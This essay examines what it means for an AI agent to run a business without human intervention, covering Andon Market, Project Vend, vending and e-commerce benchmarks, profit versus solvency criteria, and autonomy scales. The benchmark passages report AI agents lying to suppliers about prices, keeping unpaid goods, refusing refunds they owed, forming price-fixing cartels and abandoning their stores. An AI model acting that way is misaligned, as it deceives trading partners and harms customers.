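# What counts as a business run by an AI agent without human intervention

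## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

Andon Market is a gift shop in San Francisco that the press describes as run by AI. The AI is Luna, an agent that uses Anthropic's model Claude. Luna decides what to sell and how much to charge, and Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) compared its role to a chief executive's. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), published the same week, described human attendants greeting customers and restocking shelves. Andon Labs, the start-up behind the shop, employs its two full-time workers, according to Fortune (2026). Andon Labs also signed the three-year lease, at $7,500 a month, and gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Whether the shop counts as a business run by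 an AI agent without human intervention depends on what those words mean.

Experiments of this kind are recent. Andon Labs, which evaluates AI systems for safety, first built Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business. It then worked with Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, on Project Vend, in which a model ran a real snack shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. Anthropic published its account of the trial in June 2025. Andon Market extends the experiment to a shop with its own street address.

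The phrase "run by an AI without human intervention" contains three claims. The first is that a business is operating, which means it trades continuously with outside parties and meets its obligations as they fall due, whether or not it makes a profit. The second is that an AI agent chooses the stock, prices and suppliers. The third is that no human makes the agent's decisions for it, or changes, approves or rescues them, while the business is running.

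Any of these can be true while another is false. An ordinary vending machine can sell goods for days with no staff nearby, but no agent decides anything. In a simulation, an agent can make every decision although no business exists. A real shop whose agent sets all the prices still has human intervention if somebody must approve each order. In Fortune's account, Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, speaks of zero human "decision-makers", which leaves open whether the attendants, the payroll or the engineers who watch the agent's logs amount to intervention.

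Anthropic's reasons for running the office shop show why the definition matters. Anthropic wrote that models' economic usefulness is limited by their ability to work "continuously for days or weeks without needing human intervention". A snack shop is a fairly simple business, so failure there would suggest that AI management is not close, while success would point to new kinds of business and raise the question of lost jobs. Anthropic also wrote that, in the longer term, an AI that could improve itself and earn money without help would be "a striking new actor in economic and political life". The shop tests only the second ability, since an agent could sell snacks at a profit for a year without improving itself. A more immediate worry for Anthropic is that people with harmful aims could use a competent AI manager to fund those aims.

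These concerns call for different definitions. An economist estimating how much labour such a shop saves has to count the hours that people spend filling the fridge. Someone worried about an AI gathering resources beyond human control can ignore those hours, because such an AI could also hire people to stock shelves, but will want to know whether payments needed a person's approval.

### Agents, scaffolds and deployers

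Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use agents, acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of an agent. It uses the term for an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Other definitions include autonomy. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as large language models "autonomously using tools in a loop", and *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, a proposal for scoring agents by inspecting their code, starts from systems that can achieve complex goals autonomously. If autonomy is part of the definition, calling Luna an agent assumes that it decides for itself, which is the point in dispute when judging a shop. It is safer to define an agent as any AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, email or a payment card, and to leave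 open how much it decides.

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. For it to run a shop, other software must send it the latest messages and balances, read its reply, carry out any action the reply calls for, such as sending an email or changing a price, and return the result to the model. This software is the scaffold, and it includes the model's instructions, tools, memory and schedule. Engineers also call it a harness. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes it as the loop that calls the model and routes its requests to use tools.

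Any result depends on both the model and its scaffold. Anthropic's engineers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it neared the limit of the text it could handle, so they added resets to the scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have this tendency, which made the resets unnecessary. Anthropic also attributed many of the office shop's mistakes to insufficient scaffolding, and Andon Labs later gave the agent better tools. The shop's poor results therefore showed how one model performed with one set of tools in one shop, not that Claude cannot run a shop.

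Over weeks of trading, a scaffold is most useful for the memory it provides. A model can process only a limited amount of text at a time. This limit is called its context window and is counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). The full history of even a small shop would exceed it. A bigger window helps only somewhat, because recall gets worse as the window fills. Anthropic's engineers trace this partly to the design of the models, which relate every token to every other, so ten times the text means a hundred times as many pairs. Models also don't carry memory over between sessions, and VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying that each new session "begins with no memory of what came before".

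The usual remedy is for the agent to write notes to files outside the context window and read them back later. Anthropic's office shop agent, nicknamed Claudius, kept its balances and cash-flow projections this way. A scaffold can also replace old messages with a summary, which saves room but may drop a detail that matters a month later.

When an agent's notes fail, people get involved. Stan (2026) reported in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna, the AI manager, had to be reminded of a policy it had written before it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had an agent publish an iPhone app. The only human intervention they judged avoidable came when the agent could not find login details they had already given it.

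The deployer is the person or company that sets the agent up, funds it and can change or stop it. For Andon Market, that is Andon Labs. In the office shop, Anthropic and Andon Labs shared the role, but Andon Labs staff also restocked the fridge and, unknown to Claudius, acted as its wholesaler, while the customers were Anthropic employees. One customer questioned offering a 25% staff discount when nearly every customer was staff. After some discussion, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. The employee's objection could have been a customer's complaint or a correction from the deployer. This ambiguity would rarely arise in a business whose owner, supplier and customers are strangers to one another.

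### Simulations, field deployments and open-world evaluations

In a simulated benchmark, software stands in for the customers, suppliers and money, and a fixed rule computes the score. The tester can repeat the run as often as the budget allows, and a bankruptcy wastes only computing time. In a field deployment, the agent deals with real customers, stock and cash, and nobody can rerun a month.

In Project Vend, the customers and their payments were real, but the email tool could not send real emails and Andon Labs posed as the wholesaler. Each part of a business therefore needs a separate check for whether it is real. An agent that has dealt only with a friendly stand-in has not shown that it can handle a supplier who delivers late or disputes an invoice.

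Kapoor and colleagues argue that a benchmark score can overstate or understate what an agent would do in the world. It can overstate because any task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough to train for, and because a sandbox leaves out most of the complications of the real world. It can understate because an agent may fail at an incidental obstacle, one unrelated to the ability under test, such as a server crash or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle websites use to block bots). They add that the real environment may be cheaper to use than a sufficiently elaborate simulation, and cite the move from simulated retail to Project Vend as an example. Andon Labs told Observer that it also wants to use what goes wrong in its shop to improve benchmarks.

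Kapoor and colleagues use the term "open-world evaluations" for tests at the real-world end of the range. They classify each evaluation by its overall pattern across five dimensions.

| Dimension | Conventional benchmark | Open-world evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | A sandbox | Live users, services or platforms |
| Complexity and duration | Minutes or hours of human work | Days or weeks of human work, in many interdependent steps |
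| Number of tasks | A large suite | One task or a few, open to close inspection |
| Human intervention | Only to set up the environment | People may step in at incidental obstacles |
| Method of evaluation | One aggregate score over many runs | Mainly in-depth reading of the agent's logs |

The office shop fits the right-hand column fairly well, and Kapoor and colleagues include it in their survey. The category's boundaries are unclear, however. Claude's long attempt at a Pokémon game counts, although it ran in a sandbox. Anthropic's use of agents to find security holes in the Firefox browser took place in the real world, but its main purpose was to fix the holes, and Kapoor and colleagues count such work only if someone has systematically and publicly documented the agent's part. By that standard, a shop that a company has an agent run for profit, without such documentation, is a deployment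 and not an evaluation.

The rule on human intervention complicates the claim that no human intervened. Open-world evaluators usually want to know the best an agent can do, so they solve a CAPTCHA for it and let it continue. That is sensible when the aim is to measure ability, but it means an agent can succeed in this kind of test with a good deal of human help. Kapoor and colleagues warn that headline results can overstate an agent's autonomy unless the evaluators document each intervention carefully. One successful run also doesn't show how often the agent would succeed again.

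### Whether the score measures what it is named after

Autonomy, like intelligence, is what social scientists call a construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts constructs with height, which can be measured directly with a tape measure. A construct can only be measured indirectly, through a stand-in that may be a poor one. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence for what it is meant to measure.

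Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, break a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a well-known mathematics test, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer matches exactly. A flaw in any of the three can make a benchmark less valid. With 29 expert reviewers, they examined 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 78.2% defined their phenomenon, though 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. The articles date from 2018 to 2024, so the review does not cover the shop experiments, but these also have a phenomenon, a task and a metric, and their phenomenon is at least as contested.

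For agents, a single verdict of "success" can also cover several separate things. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) distinguishes whether the agent handled the task, whether it respected the policy, and whether it was right to commit to the action. A shop agent that breaks the shop's rules to refund an angry customer has handled the task but violated the policy. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists a related fault under content validity, which is that an evaluation may cover only the part of the construct that is easy to measure.

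Failing to state what an experiment measures has already caused one dispute. When an Anthropic researcher had agents write a C compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run, enthusiasts saw months of expert work done in days, while critics saw a product well short of what a competent engineer would deliver. Kapoor and colleagues attribute much of the confusion to ambiguity about what the experiment was measuring. It was strong evidence that agents can work for a long time on a well-specified task, but weaker evidence that they produce software fit for use.

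A shop's bank balance is a poor measure of all three claims in "run by an AI without human intervention", although it is exact and easy to plot. The balance can rise because a person caught a bad order in time, or fall even though the agent made every decision unaided. Bean and colleagues recommend that evaluators measure each component of a phenomenon separately. The office shop illustrates why, since Claudius chose the stock and set the prices, people filled the fridge, and the business lost money.

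## Operating a business versus earning a profit

Many shops run by people lose money in their first year but are still businesses. Most benchmarks for shopkeeping agents nevertheless rank the agents by profit, which is easier to score than operation.

A business operates if, over a stated period, it meets four conditions that an outsider can check.

| Condition | What to check | What would fail |
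|---|---|---|
| Regular trade with outside parties | Dates of sales and purchases, and who was on the other side | Sales that stop after a few weeks, or a deployer buying its own stock |
| Obligations met | Rent, invoices and refunds against the dates they fell due | Keeping goods without paying, or refusing a refund the shop owes |
| Solvency | Cash and debts, with every injection of money listed | A deployer quietly covering a shortfall |
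| Records kept | A ledger that matches the bank statements | A balance that nobody can trace to sales |

A business can trade regularly without trading daily. A seller of Christmas trees closes for most of the year, so a criterion has to include a trading schedule, set in advance, for judging the shop. Profit is not a condition, and losses matter only if they make the shop insolvent, because it can keep losing money until its capital runs out. Keeping records is a condition because nobody could verify the others without them.

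### What tax law and accounting require

Tax authorities have long had to distinguish businesses from other ways of making and losing money. In *Commissioner v. Groetzinger* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of a man who lost his job in February 1978 and spent the rest of the year betting on greyhounds. He went to the track six days a week, put in 60 to 80 hours a week and recorded his winnings and losses every day. He bet $72,032 and won $70,000, for a net loss of $2,032. Whether he owed a minimum tax of $2,142 depended on whether his gambling was a "trade or business".

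The Court held that Groetzinger's gambling was a trade or business. It required that a taxpayer pursue the activity with continuity and regularity, and mainly for income or profit. A hobby or sporadic activity would not qualify. Groetzinger's loss did not disqualify him, since he had been trying to make a living.

These two requirements do not settle every case. The U.S. Department of Justice, arguing for the tax authorities, called them "universally recognized" but insufficient, and cited an earlier ruling that a person who manages his own investments full time is not carrying on a business. It asked the Court to also require that a business offer goods or services to others. The Court refused, partly because almost every activity apart from gambling would meet that condition, which would make it useless as a test.

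Many experiments with AI agents would fail a test that requires trade with outside parties. An agent in a simulation sells to nobody, and Claudius's wholesaler was actually Andon Labs. A definition meant for agents should therefore include this requirement, even though the Court did not need it for gamblers.

The Court's requirement of a profit motive is harder to apply to AI agents because it is unclear whose motive should count. A deployer may instruct an agent to make as much money as possible but run the shop mainly to learn how agents fail. The four conditions avoid this problem by leaving motive out. The ruling also covers only particular sections of the tax code, which has no general definition of a business, so it can serve as a model for a criterion but doesn't settle whether an AI-run shop is a business.

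Accountants instead treat a firm as a going concern if it can expect to stay in business and pay its debts as they fall due. US rules require managers to assess whether the firm can meet its obligations for a year after they issue the accounts, and to disclose any substantial doubt. A start-up with enough cash can pass this test without ever having made a profit. If a large loan falls due and no bank will refinance it, even a profitable firm can fail.

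Going concern is therefore a better test of solvency than *Groetzinger*, but it allows the money to come from outside the business. A parent company's promise of support can count in a subsidiary's favour. An AI shop that would close immediately without its deployer's money could likewise pass if the deployer had committed to paying.

### How Vending-Bench keeps score

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine that costs $2 a day to keep. The agent first uses a search engine to find popular products and nearby wholesalers, then emails them. Another model, GPT-4o, writes the wholesalers' replies using real information about each one. To place an order, the agent must email the products and quantities it wants, a delivery address and an account number to charge. The goods reach its storage a few days later.

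The agent can operate the machine only by instructing a second agent, a stand-in for a person or robot on site, to stock the shelves, set the prices and collect the cash. The simulator calculates how much customers buy from each product's reference price, base level of sales and elasticity (how sharply sales fall as the price rises), then adjusts for the weekday, the season, the weather and the variety on offer. Most actions move the clock forward by between five minutes and five hours, and the agent can also skip to the next day.

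A run stops after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent cannot pay the daily fee for 10 days in a row. Each model gets five runs, and most take five to ten hours of real time. The main score is net worth at the end, which is the agent's cash plus any cash still in the machine and the wholesale value of unsold stock.

Backlund and Petersson also measured operation by reporting how many units each agent sold and how many days passed before its sales stopped. Selected results from February 2025 show that net worth is a poor guide to either.

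| Operator | Mean net worth | Mean units sold | Days until sales stopped | Share of run until sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | 1,560 | 102 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | 831 | 86 | 80% |
| Human (one run) | $844 | 344 | 67 | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | 473 | 71 | 73% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | 89 | 15 | 42% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | 23 | 8 | 13% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | 258 | 65 | 50% |

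Claude 3.5 Haiku ranks above GPT-4o, although it sold less than a tenth as much and, on average, stopped selling after eight days. Gemini 1.5 Flash ranks higher still, although it sold nothing in four of its five runs. GPT-4o sold at least 108 items in every run. GPT-4o mini sold more than the human but finished with less money because it charged too little.

In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, the agent treated its first order as delivered when it had not arrived, could not stock the machine, and announced that the business had closed. When the simulator kept charging $2 a day, the agent reported the fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. It still had $476 by its own count, well above GPT-4o's average after selling 258 items.

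Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, released in November 2025, keeps the $500 starting balance and $2 daily fee but lasts a full simulated year. The run ends early if the agent misses the fee for more than 10 consecutive days. Suppliers now try to overcharge or switch the goods, deliveries arrive late, a trusted wholesaler may go out of business, and customers ask for refunds. Agents also have better tools for taking notes and setting reminders. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

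The scoring also changed. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the single headline metric is the money in the agent's account at the end of the year. The agent's instructions say that nothing else will count. Unsold stock, which added to net worth in the original, now adds nothing to the score. This removes one distortion, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached its highest net worth in a run where it kept ordering goods it already had in storage. But the headline result no longer includes units sold or days until sales stop. Andon Labs does chart each model's average balance across the year, where an idle agent would show up as a long decline of $2 a day.

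Vending-Bench scores have risen a great deal. Earlier in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was well ahead of Gemini 3 Pro with just over $8,000, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. GPT-6 Astra now leads with an average of $15,515. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), posted on 24 September, GPT-6 Sol came second with $14,428, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Claude Opus 5.5, the newest Opus, made only $9,235. Epoch AI reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, roughly four times Astra's result.

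The high balances in this table are fair evidence that the agents operated the business. Andon Labs found that the best models used tools at a steady rate throughout the year, and an agent can't turn $500 into $15,000 without selling a lot of drinks. Low balances are weaker evidence, because a poor trader and an agent that has given up can finish with similar amounts.

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run competing vending machines at the same location. Each agent is scored separately, and they may undercut one another, trade or cooperate. Over four games between the three newest models, Andon Labs recorded an average of $10,530 for GPT-6 Sol, about $3,900 less than it made alone. An agent's balance in the Arena, like a real shop's, depends on who else is selling, so a good manager with many competitors can end up with the same balance as a mediocre one with none.

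### An idle agent can outrank a working one

Suppose two agents each start with $500 and owe a fee of $2 a day. One does nothing, so after 100 days it has paid $200 in fees and has $300 left. The other sells snacks every day but prices them badly and loses $3 a day, including the fee, so it has $200 left. The idle agent has the higher balance, though only the other agent operated a business.

In general, an agent that earns *m* dollars a day from trade, after paying for its goods but before the fee, has this much after *t* days:

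balance = 500 + (*m* − 2) × *t*

For the idle agent *m* is 0, and for the bad trader it is −1. Any agent with a negative *m* ranks below one that never opened. The *Groetzinger* test correctly distinguishes the two, because only the trader has acted with continuity and regularity. The going-concern test does not, because without new money the trader has 66 full days left and the idle agent has 150, both less than a year.

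A longer run helps because the idle agent's money lasts 250 days. Over a full year it goes bankrupt, and Vending-Bench 2 would end its run soon afterwards. In the original benchmark, runs usually reached the message limit first. Among the main models Backlund and Petersson tested, o3-mini lasted longest, at 222 days, which is too short for the fee alone to use up $500. When they removed the fee for GPT-4o mini, sales did not rise, and the agent tended to get stuck waiting for the next day.

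Even after a full year, an agent that stopped trading early can have a higher balance than one that traded throughout. An agent that clears $20 a day after the fee for 60 days and then shuts down finishes the year with $1,090, while one that clears $1 a day all year finishes with $865. Counting the days until sales stop would show that the first agent was closed for five-sixths of the year.

The same thing happens with real money. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AIs think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit in the real world. Exhibit Volume had made no sales and was $18 down, while Santa Picked Up had made four and was $177 down. Exhibit Volume therefore ranks higher on profit, although only Santa Picked Up had any trade to assess. Early spending might still pay off later, so these figures can't show which is the better business.

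### Measuring whether the agent is still at work

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) measures both activity and money. An agent runs an online store for 365 simulated days, choosing from 98,843 real products listed on 1688, a Chinese wholesale marketplace owned by Alibaba. The agent starts with 2,000 yuan in cash and a 1,000 yuan security deposit, and can list up to 50 products at a time.

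The store holds no stock. When a customer orders, the simulator immediately buys the item from the supplier with the agent's cash. The customer's payment arrives some time after delivery. In the meantime, the customer may cancel, ask for a refund or leave a bad review, and some of these lead to fines. If the agent can't pay a fine, the simulator takes it from the deposit, and the store closes when the deposit is gone.

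Growth is therefore risky, because each new order uses cash before it brings any in. A store can run out of money while making a profit on every sale. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), another simulated year of online retail, two GPT-5.5 runs went bankrupt as early as day 17, before any revenue had settled.

The agent in MerchantBench can act every 12 hours, using 26 tools, which gives it 730 decision windows in the year. Its final score is

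*R* = *B* + *D* + *I* + *Q*

where *B* is cash, *D* the deposit, *I* funds in transit and *Q* money that customers still owe. The agent earns no points along the way. Shi and colleagues also report orders, fines, the store's rating and a "sustained window rate". To get this rate, they take every 30-day stretch of the year, work out the share of decision windows in which the agent used at least one tool, and keep the lowest share. An agent that acted in every window for eleven months and did nothing in the twelfth would score zero.

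Eight models ran stores in two scaffolds, three times each. ReAct is a minimal loop, while Hermes adds memory, planning and the ability to run code. For comparison, a simple program that followed fixed rules and three people with no experience of online selling also ran their own stores.

| Operator | Mean final assets (yuan) | Mean orders | Sustained window rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 217,610 | 9,442 | 100% |
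| Qwen3.7-Max in Hermes | 59,460 | 1,929 | 22.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Hermes | 52,930 | 3,251 | 66.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in ReAct | 40,890 | 996 | 99.4% |
| Rule-based program | 24,480 | 1,605 | 100% |
| Qwen3.7-Max in ReAct | 20,660 | 925 | 11.1% |

The best AI result was 27.3% of the human average. The rule-based program beat six of the 16 combinations of model and scaffold. It only made daily checks, dropped products that were inactive or had supplier trouble, and replaced them with products from a market report.

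Qwen3.7-Max in Hermes made the most money of any AI configuration, although in its quietest month it acted in fewer than a quarter of its windows. The store could still trade while the agent was idle, because once products are listed, orders come in and the simulator fulfils them without the agent. A criterion for operating a business therefore needs to include orders, since the sustained window rate measures only the agent's activity.

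The difference between operating a business and earning a profit matters for claims about AI management. In one run, Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 that its store could not recover, then took no action in 355 of the remaining 523 windows. In another, Qwen3.7-Max misremembered day 285 as the end of the year and stopped filling empty slots with 83 days to go. It noticed the error only after that date had passed. No human intervened in either run, but the agents also left their stores unmanaged for long periods. A business can keep trading after its manager stops managing it, and its bank balance does not show when that happened.

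### Whether profit should be required

There are good reasons to score agents on profit. Profit sums up hundreds of decisions about stock, prices and suppliers in a single figure, so nobody has to argue over how much weight each deserves. It lets evaluators rank models on a common scale and gives forecasting questions an earnings target that is easy to state. It also discourages padding, because if sales alone counted, an agent could do well by selling cheaply, as GPT-4o mini did when it outsold the human.

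*AutoVend* (2026), a benchmark in which agents run vending operations, argues that final results reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. In *E-Commerce Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most, ending with about 14 times its starting stake, but ranked 16th of 18 at avoiding fraud, which a deployer choosing a manager would want to know. The solvency condition limits padding, because an agent that sells below cost eventually cannot pay its bills. Profit can be used to rank operating businesses without being part of the definition of operating a business.

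Profit can also be unreliable even for ranking agents, partly because of luck. Qwen3.7-Max in Hermes had the highest average in MerchantBench, but the standard deviation of its three runs was 55.1% of that average, compared with 3.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol in ReAct. The usual solution is to run the test more times and publish the spread, which works for a simulation but not for a real shop.

Profit also depends on who pays the costs. According to Andon Labs, a simulated year costs $104 in fees to the model's maker with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with Astra. Those fees are small beside a profit of $14,000 or $15,000 but would be large for a real snack fridge. A deployer that leaves them out of the shop's accounts can make a loss look like a profit. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the benchmark, lists token costs among the agent's instructions, so the simulated account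 may already cover some of these fees.

Someone who defends profit as the test could reply that the accounts should include every cost at its market price. Andon Labs partly did this with its real vending machines by charging a fee when an agent asked for help with restocking, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Computing, rent and restocking have market prices that are easy to find. The time an engineer spends fixing the agent's memory is harder to price, and it may be the largest subsidy in an experiment.

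All seven machines in that report stood in the offices of AI companies or firms close to the industry, where people may buy a drink because an AI chose it. Those sales still count toward profit, but the profit may not predict how an agent would do elsewhere, such as in a hospital corridor. Placing another machine in an ordinary building, or waiting longer for the novelty to wear off, would be a reasonable check.

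The most serious objection is that an agent can make money by cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that a previous distributor had charged it about 21% less than it had really paid. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never been charged for, and Grok 4.7 refused most refunds. In the Arena, Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price-fixing cartel in all six of its games. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a model that behaved better than its predecessors also made less money.

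Andon Labs found that Astra, the top earner, never lied, so a high score evidently does not require cheating. An evaluator could also disqualify dishonest runs, but someone would have to read the logs to find them. Andon Labs counts a false price as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it at the time, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up, and a bank balance shows neither. Some of this misconduct is already a failure to operate, because an agent that refuses a refund it owes, or keeps goods without paying, has not met its obligations, however much money it has at the end.

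Requiring profit would also merge two different kinds of failure. Autonomy and profit can occur in any combination:

| | Profitable | Not profitable |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent makes the decisions** | GPT-6 Astra in Vending-Bench 2, in simulation only | The Wall Street Journal's office kiosk |
| **The agent does not** | MerchantBench's rule-based program, or any successful shop run by people | A shop whose owner approves each order and still loses money |

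The kiosk had one agent as shopkeeper and another as chief executive. Futurism reports that it started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. San Francisco's AI-run store was also losing money in September 2026, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Requiring a profit would exclude both the kiosk and the shop whose owner approves everything, even though the kiosk failed because of bad decisions and the other shop's agent made no final decisions.

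### Solvency without subsidy

If operating a business seems too weak a criterion and earning a profit too strict, a middle criterion can require the business to pay all its costs, at market prices, from its starting capital and its own sales throughout a stated period. The business may lose money during that period as long as it doesn't run out.

How demanding this is depends on the capital and the length of the run. With capital *C*, a daily fee *f* and a run of *T* days, the business stays solvent to the end only if its average daily margin before the fee satisfies

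*m* ≥ *f* − *C* / *T*

With $500 and a $2 daily fee, an agent can survive 250 days with no margin. To last a year it needs a margin of about 63 cents a day, and to last 1,000 days it needs $1.50. As the run gets longer, the requirement approaches $2 a day, the point at which the shop breaks even, so staying solvent over a very long run requires coming close to making a profit. This formula covers only the average margin, and a shop can still fail in a bad month, as the stores that went bankrupt on day 17 did.

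A large initial sum weakens the test in the same way. Andon Market's $100,000 would cover 13 months of its rent with no sales. The criterion should therefore specify the starting capital in advance, set a period long enough that a shop with no sales would run out of money, and bar the deployer from adding more later. This is stricter than the standard for ordinary companies, which often raise new funds. But an outside investor who expects a return has judged the business worth backing, while a deployer who adds money may only want the experiment to continue.

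An agent that is solvent without subsidy must still trade regularly to count as a business. Otherwise, the agent that earned its money in 60 days and then shut down would pass. Together, these conditions address the concern about self-supporting AI systems better than a profit target does, because an agent that breaks even can keep operating without its deployer's money, while one that made a fortune in a single month may have stopped trading by the end of the year.

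## What autonomy means, and how it differs from capability and permission

Evidence that a business operates doesn't show who runs it, because a shop can trade every day and pay its bills while its owner makes all the decisions. Reports on AI shops often address this by calling the agent "autonomous", but that word can mean four different things.

Capability is what the agent could do if allowed. Permission is what the deployer allows it to do without asking. Exercised autonomy is what the agent decided during the run. Absence of oversight means only that nobody was watching. Each can be present without the other three.

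| Property | Example in which only this property is present |
|---|---|
| Capability | An owner has a model that could run her shop, but uses it only for advice. She reads all of it and makes every choice herself. |
| Permission | An owner gives a weak model a payment card and full authority to buy stock. It cannot compare suppliers, so it asks her what to order every time. |
| Exercised autonomy | An agent under orders to leave prices alone cuts them below cost while an engineer watches. |
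| Absence of oversight | A coin-operated machine sells cans in an unstaffed station at prices its owner chose. |

Real shops combine these properties. Luna has permission to spend money and exercises autonomy over stock and prices, but it does so under oversight.

Only the autonomy an AI exercised bears directly on whether it ran a particular shop in a particular month, and establishing that requires a record of the month. Test scores are evidence of capability, and the deployer's instructions are evidence of permission. How closely an owner watches the AI matters less than whether the owner changes its decisions. An owner who ignores the logs for a month and then cancels an order has intervened more than one who reads them every evening and does nothing.

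In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) mention the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between negative freedom, the absence of outside constraints, and positive freedom, the capacity to pursue goals without help. Permission is close to negative freedom, and capability is close to positive freedom. They define autonomy for AI agents as the capacity to act without external direction or control, but an agent could have that capacity for years without using it.

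### Scales of autonomy

Engineers graded autonomy long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which rates the risks of agents that companies build for themselves, traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work. ARC itself uses the five levels that Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) proposed in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*.

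Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user's involvement. They treat this as a choice that developers make separately from capability. To illustrate, they take one agent with a fixed model, set of tools and request, and describe how it would work at each level. Only the user's role changes. If the task were ordering stock for a shop, the roles would look roughly like this:

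| Level | User's role | How the shop orders stock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The owner plans the order, and the agent looks things up when she asks |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and the owner can take over the agent's part |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and places the order, asking the owner about her preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent does everything except what it cannot do alone, such as a payment that needs her consent |
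| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the owner can only read its logs or shut it down |

At level 3 the agent asks the owner what she wants, while at level 4 it chooses first and asks her only to approve or reject its choice.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead grade what a system can do independently of the people it acts for. At A.0, the lowest level, it can act only as those people dictate. At A.3, it can do most tasks alone but needs their input on critical ones. At A.4, it can do every task alone in certain circumstances. At A.5, it can do everything without oversight or control.

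Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate three other properties separately from autonomy: generality, the complexity of the agent's goals, and efficacy, which is how much the agent can change its surroundings. An agent that can affect the physical world only through people works in what they call a "mediated" environment. On their efficacy scale, which ends at E.5, an agent with intermediate impact rates E.3 in a mediated environment and E.4 if it can move objects itself. On this view, Luna's need for people to restock the shelves limits its efficacy but does not by itself reduce its autonomy.

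Morris and colleagues (2023) rank the roles an AI can play, from tool to consultant, collaborator, expert and finally "agent", a word they reserve in this scale for fully autonomous AI. Lassiter and Bent (2026) reproduce the scale in *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of how researchers define and test agents. Morris and colleagues expect greater capability to make higher levels possible, but as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes in its summary, capability doesn't determine which role people should choose.

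### Driving levels and the operating domain

The best-known scale of this kind is for cars. It comes from SAE International, an association of automotive engineers, and is known as J3016. The latest revision, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), has six levels:

- At Level 0 a person does all the driving.
- At Level 1 the system helps with either steering or speed, and at Level 2 with both, under a person's constant supervision.
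- At Level 3 the system drives under defined conditions, but a person must take over after an alert or an obvious malfunction.
- At Level 4 the system also drives under defined conditions, and safety does not depend on a person taking over.
- At Level 5 the system can drive in any conditions that a human could.

The defined conditions, such as dry motorways in daylight, are the system's operational design domain. Inside that domain, a Level 4 system, like a Level 5 system, doesn't need a human driver.

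A shop can have an operating domain too, such as one location, goods under $50 and suppliers who take card payments. Stating the domain in advance prevents the deployer from presenting a shop that faced only easy conditions as proof that the agent could run any shop. It also prevents critics from failing the agent over a lawsuit outside that domain.

Levels 3 and 4 differ in who deals with a failure. SAE International's 2021 edition gives the example of a Level 4 system that loses all power and still reaches a "minimal risk condition", roughly a safe stop. For a shop, that might mean placing no more orders, refunding customers for goods that will not arrive and paying outstanding bills. An agent that could do this when its main supplier collapsed would resemble a Level 4 car, while one that needed the owner to step in would be closer to Level 3.

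SAE International assigns roles by a system's design, regardless of what people do in practice. A driver who stops watching the road while a Level 1 system controls the speed is still the driver. This makes sense for assigning responsibility, because drivers should not become passengers by neglecting their job. But it can mislead us about who ran a shop. If an owner approves every order without reading it, which Feng and colleagues call rubber stamping, she is formally the approver, but the agent has chosen the stock.

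The 2021 edition also lists "autonomous" and "self-driving" as deprecated terms. People who write about AI-run shops still use "autonomous", so they need to say which scale they mean.

### Where the scales conflict

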